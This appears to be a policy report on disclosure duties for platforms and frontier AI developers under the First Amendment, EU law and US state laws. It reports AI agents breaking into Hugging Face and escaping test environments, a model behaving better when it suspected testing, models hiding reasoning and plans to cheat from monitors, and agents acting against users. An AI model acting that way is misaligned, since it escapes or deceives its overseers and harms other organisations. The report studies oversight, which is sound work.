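Requiring developers to disclose test results also carries some First Amendment risk. Like X's reports, test results aren't advertisements, so a developer could argue that they aren't commercial speech. But the Ninth Circuit has treated required warnings on retail products as commercial speech, and a report that a model can help with a cyberattack seems more like a product warning than a political opinion. Drug companies and airlines also have to report safety problems, and a judge would probably hesitate to endanger those rules.

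Demands for a developer's own judgement are riskier. If a law asks why a developer considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, or makes it describe its work using the state's definition of a catastrophe, the developer could object, as X did, that it is being made to express an opinion in the government's language. This objection seems weaker for frontier models, because people disagree much less about what counts as mass deaths than about what counts as misinformation. To avoid it, a legislature could ask only for the test, the result and the safeguards, and leave the judgement to its own officials. Those officials would then not get the company's reasons for its design, which are the kind of explanation American law protects most from compelled disclosure.

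### Claims of secrecy

xAI's other main argument is that AB 2013 destroys its trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answers that xAI hasn't named a single secret it would have to publish.

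American law can treat a trade secret as property, which the government may not take without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data, the Supreme Court held that publishing the data could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality when the company submitted it, but not if the company knew the rules allowed publication. xAI therefore seems to have a stronger takings claim for models it released before California passed AB 2013 than for later ones. But advance notice may not be enough to defeat such a claim. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose each brand's ingredients as a condition of selling cigarettes there.

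In the EU, a claim of secrecy mostly limits who sees the information, as with redacted audit reports and secure rooms for researchers. A platform can't withhold data from the Commission just by calling it a trade secret, but officials must keep it confidential. The EU's AI Act similarly requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, to request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk, and to delete it when they no longer need it.

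A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she asked how the check worked. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interests against the company's and decide what she should be told.

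California's SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify what it removed as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. An investigator can later use that version to find out whether the trade secret claim was honest.

Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen (2024) argue in *Researcher Access to Social Media Data* that medicine has already solved much of this problem. Clinical trials also involve private records and commercial secrets, and drug companies resisted sharing their data for years. US law now requires public summaries of many trials, and researchers can apply for some individual patients' data under stricter conditions. Morten and colleagues stress that this required more than a law, because public institutions had to organise the data and enforce the rules. Their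 comparison probably suits tests of AI models better than it suits social media feeds, because a test, like a trial, has a fixed design and a result.

### Privacy

Companies often cite privacy as a reason to withhold data, but EU privacy law can also require them to explain more. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. In the Board's view, showing someone particular content through a recommender system may sometimes count as an automated "decision" about them, notably if it can have serious consequences. The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, entitles people to an explanation of such decisions, as in the Austrian case. Recommending a video would rarely qualify, but never showing a job advertisement to women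 might.

The EDPB also expects platforms to present the non-profiling feed on equal terms with the main one and to respect the user's choice. While the non-profiling feed is on, the platform shouldn't keep collecting data to profile the user. If a platform identifies a systemic risk, it will probably also have to write a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's version of a risk report. Regulators could check that assessment against the platform's systemic risk report for contradictions, much as Trujillo and colleagues compared X's moderation records with its transparency report.

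Privacy protections can also deprive auditors of useful evidence. The Board tells platforms to avoid age checks that clearly identify people, and not to store users' estimated ages permanently just to meet the DSA's duty to protect minors. An auditor therefore can't count on having every user's age on record to see how many children a platform missed. The auditor could test the age check on volunteers whose ages it knows, which would give the accuracy figure missing from EY's audit of YouTube.

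The guidelines have no chapter on researchers' access to data under Article 40, where disputes about privacy are especially likely. But they say that the Commission, national coordinators and privacy authorities should consult one another when their cases overlap. This should make it harder for a company to use one regulator's rules as an excuse for disobeying another's.

### Action against outside researchers

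Companies have also cited privacy and their terms of service to stop researchers from collecting data without the companies' permission. In 2020 New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Outside experts had checked the extension for security and privacy, according to Morten and colleagues. Facebook suspended the researchers' accounts in August 2021, citing people's privacy and an earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Commission publicly rejected this explanation, saying the settlement didn't bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

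AlgorithmWatch had a similar dispute with Facebook over Instagram. About 1,500 volunteers installed its extension, and the results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke its terms of service and possibly the GDPR, because the extension also collected posts from people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch said Facebook had threatened "more formal engagement". The group ended the project that July and deleted the data because it feared a lawsuit it couldn't afford. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

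In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported that X left many hateful posts online. X accused the group of breaking its terms of service by scraping posts and demanded compensation for lost advertising. In *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024), hosted by the Knight Institute, a federal judge dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeal judges also sounded sceptical in autumn 2026, and that one doubted the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

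By then the case had lasted more than three years. A small research group may not survive a case that long even if it is likely to win, and AlgorithmWatch gave up before anyone had sued. The Commission's decision against X protects scraping only for research on risks in the EU, so an American team studying an American election would still depend on the company's tolerance or a sympathetic judge.

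## What AI developers must already explain

Frontier developers already owe explanations to several audiences. The European Commission's AI Office gets the most detailed account, mostly in confidence. California makes developers publish a shorter one, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. ChatGPT comes under the DSA's strictest duties that same month. Officials in the EU and the US have also begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but had published no findings by early December 2026.

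### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Every company offering such a model must document how it built and tested the model and publish a summary of the training data. Companies offering the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

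Most of the large developers comply through a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

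A signatory with one of the most capable models gives the AI Office four kinds of document. BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* is the source for the incident reporting deadlines.

| Document | What it explains | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | How the developer built the model, and from what | On request |
| Safety framework | How the developer assesses severe risks and decides which safeguards a model needs | Before release |
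| Model report | The risks of one model, the tests and safeguards, and why the developer accepts the remaining risk | Before release |
| Incident report | What went wrong and what the developer did about it | Within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or five for a serious cybersecurity breach |

Under the DSA, TikTok could rate a risk as "medium" without saying how much repetition its feed allowed. But the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to define tiers of risk, justify which ones it considers acceptable, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. The developer must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and log every change to the framework with the reason for it. An official can then hold the developer to tiers it set in advance. But the developer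 still chooses those tiers, much as Meta chose what "reasonable certainty" about a child's age meant, and a company that sets them high will seldom cross them.

The model report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each relevant test. An official might see from these whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because the testing software crashed. Five is a small sample, though the AI Office can ask for more. If a model does something alarming in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that none of the five examples shows it.

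These reports also arrive much earlier than platforms' risk assessments, which the public first read up to 15 months after the events they covered. But the public gets less from them, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks.

### Powers to check the answers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to compel answers from AI developers. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text of the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the 3% limit to missing and misleading answers too, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for companies that withhold information.

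This seems a better design than the DSA's, which punishes a bad answer far less than the breach it may hide. Suppose that a developer expects an honest answer to cost it the full 3%, and that the Commission can add another 3% for lying. On money alone, lying pays only if the developer puts the chance of discovery below 50%, compared with about 86% under the DSA. (If the Commission can't add the two fines together, the advantage disappears.)

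The Commission can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the source code, the model's parameters and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so the company can't watch what officials are testing. Platforms choose their own auditors under the DSA, but here the Commission can appoint outside experts, after considering their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous year. If the danger is urgent, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

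Few regulators have such access to a company's technology, but the AI Office may not have enough staff to use it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

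The European Commission also plans to use its formal powers sparingly. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice, with formal powers available if they fall short. Companies may be franker in such talks than in a case that could end in a fine. But outsiders can't see what officials asked or whether anything changed as a result, and a developer that gives a vague answer risks little until the Commission makes a formal request.

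### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must give most of the required explanations to the public. The law covers companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

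The state's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

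New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

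The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $500 million, about the smallest that California's heaviest duties cover, would owe at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would owe at most 0.002%, while the EU could fine it $1.5 billion. The states probably rely more on publicity, and on published statements that employees, investors and rival companies can contradict.

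### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. ChatGPT began as a chatbot that answered from what its model had learned in training. It now searches the web automatically when a question calls for it, and links to its sources (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The DSA defines a search engine as any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format" (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition, and OpenAI did not object.

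The Commission could have tried to call ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that OpenAI might have welcomed that label, because the law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that its answers were someone else's content.

Nobody yet knows how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, and PYMNTS reports that the company's published figures count only people who use search. Stan, citing Politico, writes that the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for.

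In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say they think the chat function could be one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of its service. The Commission's powers could therefore allow it to examine the chat function, since the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that it can investigate related systems "where applicable". Before the designation, Joan Barata, a legal scholar quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, warned that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He would separate tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers.

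Vermeulen and Lemoine's argument is strongest where the same model answers with and without a web search. If the model invents facts about elections, it will probably do so in both cases, so OpenAI can hardly assess that risk for search alone. The argument is weaker for a teenager who confides in ChatGPT for hours and never triggers a search. The designation may miss that case, which is one of those that worry people most.

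OpenAI must meet the duties within four months of notification, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. News reports gave different dates. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, gave the end of December, which fits the Commission's deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which is only three months after notification.

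OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, hire an independent auditor, give vetted researchers access to data, keep a public archive of advertisements and explain its algorithms to regulators who ask. If its first audit takes as long to be published as the first platforms' audits did, the public won't read it until about April 2028. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models the audit describes.

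Some of these duties, such as offering a version without profiling, are hard to apply to a chatbot. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests OpenAI could meet the profiling duty by letting users switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. But a user may reveal their job, illness and politics within a single conversation, and ChatGPT will use all of it in its next answer. A chatbot that ignored what the user had just said would be useless, so the Commission will have to decide how much of a conversation counts as profiling.

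The advertising archive raises a more practical dispute, over whether OpenAI must publish advertisers' "context hints". In August, a week before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements beneath ChatGPT's answers in 31 markets. Advertisers supply the hints to describe the conversations where their products may be relevant. If OpenAI published them, anyone could check whether a company had asked to advertise to people describing symptoms of an illness. OpenAI might reply that the archive only has to list the groups of people an advertiser targets, and that hints describe conversations rather than groups of people.

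Researchers may also find less public data on ChatGPT than on a social network, because most conversations are private. They can send ChatGPT their own questions and record the answers, much as sock-puppet auditors record a feed. To learn what real users see, they would need data donations or an approved request for internal data.

Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* points out that OpenAI's duties under the DSA don't correspond exactly to those under the AI Act. This will mean extra work for the company, but it may help the Commission, which enforces both sets of duties and could compare what OpenAI writes about the same model in its risk assessment and its model report.

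### Counting users or computation

The DSA applies to services with enough users, while the AI laws mostly apply to models trained with enough computation. Legislators chose computation because developers can estimate it before release, and because more computation used to be a fairly reliable sign of a more capable model.

The link between training compute and capability has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability.

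The effect differs from law to law. Take a new model that a large developer trained with 6 × 10^25 operations:

| Law | What triggers the duties | Does this model count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers that have over $500 million in revenue | No |
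| DSA | 45 million monthly users of the service in the EU | Only if it powers a designated service |

In the EU, Anthropic's statement probably changes little. A model can fall below 10^26 operations and still be well above 10^25, and the Commission can designate a capable model even below 10^25. The EU's difficulty is that its threshold could cover too many models. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. The AI Office would then have to divide its 38 safety staff among many models far from the frontier.

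In California the gap is more serious. A company that has trained one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer, so it must still publish a safety framework. But it must publish a report on a new model only if that model also exceeds the threshold. By Kaplan's figures, Anthropic may not have had to publish one for most of the models it released in 2026. The exact number depends on how Anthropic counted computation, because SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

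Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so readers may notice no difference. The difference would matter if a developer wanted to stop publishing them, or if it trained an efficient model that it preferred not to discuss. California foresaw the problem, and SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027. A threshold based on test results would track ability more closely, but it would give developers a reason to test less thoroughly. The revenue threshold is harder to avoid, and legislators could rely on it more.

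Counting users has a different weakness. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no users, so the DSA doesn't cover it, however capable it is.

### How good the disclosures are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose how much computation they used. The 13 companies in its December 2025 edition averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from revised indicators that were harder to meet and from the addition of new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computation, and how people use their models after release.

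The index measures how much a company discloses, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean that its models are the safest. Scores also depend on which questions are asked. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gave 45% of its marks to safety tests and critical risks, and used language models to score each developer's documents. It put xAI among the best, at about 80%. Both scores can be right, because a company may describe its safety tests at length and reveal almost nothing about its data. Two auditors can likewise disagree about whether a feed favours a party if they measure different things.

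A regulator concerned with severe risks can find better evidence in a study of the safety frameworks themselves. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Developers can object that nuclear power and aviation had decades to work out their methods, and that a strict grader can make any young field look bad. But this objection applies less to the 52% figure, which counts only practices that at least one AI company had already adopted.

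Developers disclose even less about agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agents. Only four had a system card of their own. For 25, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information on testing by outsiders. Many agents run on another company's model, which may have its own system card, but a test of the model alone doesn't show what it will do with access to someone's email and files.

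All of these studies appeared before the Commission could enforce the AI Act and before most of the state laws took effect, so disclosure may have improved since. They also cover only what companies make public. The AI Office may hold far better reports, but outsiders cannot grade them.

### The first official questions

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident, according to Soares. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations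 as soon as that month.

The companies may have a legal defence. Some lawyers told the press that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Code supports the opposite reading, because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so whether the exemption applies may depend on whether the models were already on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to demand an explanation of an unreleased agent that has attacked another company, even though it can demand one of a chatbot that everyone can test.

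SB 53 covers models that developers use only internally, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent's break-in to a company's servers might not qualify if nobody was hurt. The EU's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits such a break-in better.

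In the US, the first known federal demands came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

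The FTC can already act against AI developers for unfair or deceptive business practices, without a law on frontier models. To show deception, it has to compare what a company told the public with what the company did. Published safety frameworks and system cards record what the company said, and the FTC can subpoena evidence of what it did. Deception is much easier to show when a developer made a precise promise, such as running a certain test before every release, than when it promised only "appropriate" testing.

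## Which mechanisms work for frontier models

Regulators need ways to check what OpenAI or Anthropic tells them. Some methods that worked on recommender feeds will miss the worst risks from frontier models, but others should work better on models than they did on feeds.

### How models differ from feeds

A feed can't harm anyone until it has users, but a model can do damage before release, as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during an internal test at OpenAI, and one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. Outsiders could not have caught the problem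 by testing OpenAI's products, because they had no access to the prototype.

Some facts about models are also dangerous to publish. Platforms worry that spammers will exploit published ranking weights, but a platform can change its weights. If a developer published exactly how its testers got a model to help with a biological weapon, others could repeat the method, and the developer couldn't take the information back. For the most severe risks, developers can usually publish a test's result but not its full method.

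A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, worked with OpenAI to train the company's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model often noted in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, and further experiments showed that it behaved better when it did. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions later joint work in which awareness of oversight again affected models' behaviour. A model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's diesel cars, which engineers had to program to detect emissions tests.

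Anyone with an account can test a released model directly. A researcher can submit the same job application to a chatbot a thousand times under one name and a thousand times under another, then compare the answers. The first set of answers serves as the baseline for the second, so the test avoids most of the arguments about baselines that arise in audits of feeds. Nobody outside X can run X's ranking model on the same post with and without a paid checkmark.

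### Asking a model for its reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the explanation that regulators could never get for a feed's recommendations. To test whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, researchers add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

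A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, and someone reading only its reasoning couldn't have known that anything was missing.

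*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because the steps it does include may be ones the model used. Its experiments covered only small models, of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions. But the objection is probably stronger for frontier agents, because a model would struggle to carry out a plan over several days without leaving some trace of it in its reasoning, whereas it can pick a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down.

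A regulator should therefore treat a chain of thought like a company's internal emails, which may omit the real motive but can still show what somebody planned and when. It should also not punish developers merely because a model's reasoning looks alarming. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI research in which models openly planned to cheat on a task and then did so. When developers penalise such thoughts in training, models can learn to hide them and cheat anyway.

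This evidence may become scarcer. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited the company's disclosure that its new GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its thinking when it was aware of monitoring. The office also cited safety researchers who warned that technical changes in Astra could make future investigations harder.

### Testing from outside

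Outside testers can disprove a safety claim much more easily than they can confirm one. If a developer says its model refuses to help with a certain crime, a single detailed answer proves the claim false. But if the model refuses all 1,000 varied requests that testers send, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With 10 million similar requests a day, that is up to 30,000 daily failures. The testers may also have missed the wording that a determined criminal would find.

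*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit takes more than sending prompts and reading answers. Testers who can also examine a model's parameters can search systematically for inputs that make it fail, and can retrain it to see whether its safeguards merely hide a dangerous ability. The paper also argues that testers should see documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

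Most outsiders still don't have this access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Readers of these assessments rarely learn the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Undisclosed changes cause the same problem for researchers studying frontier models as for those studying feeds. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most didn't make clear when they had changed a model or the filters around it. A researcher who got a different answer a month later couldn't tell whether the first result had been a fluke or the developer had fixed the fault.

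Testers also need to know that the developer won't ban or sue them. To find out whether a model will help a criminal, they have to send the kind of request a criminal would send. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers could suspend researchers' accounts for sending such requests, that few had adequate appeals processes, and that their promises of legal protection might be too weak to reassure anyone. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours for good-faith research, one against lawsuits and one against losing an account.

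To keep criminals from claiming protection as researchers, a university or another independent body could vouch for testers in advance, and the protection could depend on their behaviour. Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice, and would take care that someone remains liable for real harm. A safe harbour would place little burden on developers, and a similar one for platforms might have allowed AlgorithmWatch to continue its Instagram study. But a safe harbour protects only the access that testers already have, so it wouldn't have let anyone test OpenAI's prototype.

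### Data on how people use models

A test can show what a model can do, but not how often it does it to real people. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers shared no information about usage trends. Some have since published usage studies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, used software to sort more than a million messages by topic without researchers having to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in the year to June 2025.

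In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. Only the company can produce figures like these, and outsiders can't check them. The estimate depends on software that flags these signs. If the software wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, about two thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. An auditor could measure this error without reading private messages by running the software on conversations that volunteers had donated and clinicians had labelled.

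Data donation works less well for finding such cases. OpenAI's estimate implies one or two affected people among 1,000 donors in a given week, and a 22% chance of none. Affected people are probably also less likely to donate. Donations are better suited to studying common uses, such as schoolwork or questions about elections. Researchers can also give people free access to a chatbot in return for their conversations. The WildChat project had collected a million conversations this way by 2024. But people who know that researchers will read their messages may write different ones.

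Neither method covers agents that a developer runs inside its own company. The usage data for those agents is in the developer's logs, which outsiders can see only with the developer's permission or a legal power to access them.

### Auditors for AI developers

Auditors of AI developers could get access to these logs, but their audits could have the same faults as those under the DSA, where the platform chooses and pays the auditor and often supplies the definitions. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid these faults by proposing four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company, including its decisions and its internal use of AI. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers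 to reach this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

The paper also calls for audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. This would suit models well, since a developer may alter a model within weeks of an audit. Several of its authors work for organisations that already evaluate models and would probably benefit from more demand for audits, but its criticisms closely match the record of platform audits.

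Companies have begun to try parts of this. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September 2026. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. The table compares the DSA's audits with the proposal and with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

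| | Platform audits under the DSA | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Transluce's six-week pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The platform pays | Look for ways to make auditors depend less on the company's money | No fee, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Choice of auditor | The platform chooses, and can switch | Standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor | OpenAI approves each member of staff |
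| Access | All relevant data, by law | Model internals, training records, governance records and interviews | A handful of models, past test runs and selected internal tests, with OpenAI deciding on any further requests |
| Benchmarks | Often the platform's own definitions | Auditors can set their own | Transluce judges OpenAI's tests and can add some of its own |
| Publication | The report, with confidential passages removed | A summary for the public and the full report for the board and sometimes regulators | A report that OpenAI can redact, with no results on unreleased models |

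The pilot handles payment better than the DSA does, but it handles access worse. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the gaps. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it cannot publish results about unreleased models, the kind for which outsiders most need an auditor.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz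 (2026) welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, because Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### What invited evaluators have found

Specialist evaluators have already examined developers more deeply than the accounting firms examined most platforms' risk assessments. In 2026 METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. One of them later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. Both teams found new weaknesses. METR also reviews sections of Anthropic's risk reports. Its November review, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, raised concern in the field, according to NPR.

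In May METR published a joint report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had let it test internal models. The report recorded 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one. The companies could decide which of their confidential evidence was published but had no editorial control over the conclusions. Covering four companies at once also made it harder for any one of them to dismiss the problem as a rival's mistake.

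Government institutes have often had access on similar terms. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, by agreement with the company. The institutes are better placed than METR to test a model's knowledge of weapons, because they can consult people with access to classified information. But an institute that depends on an agreement can't insist on keeping its access when the developer has something to hide. The European Commission, by contrast, can now compel access to a model.

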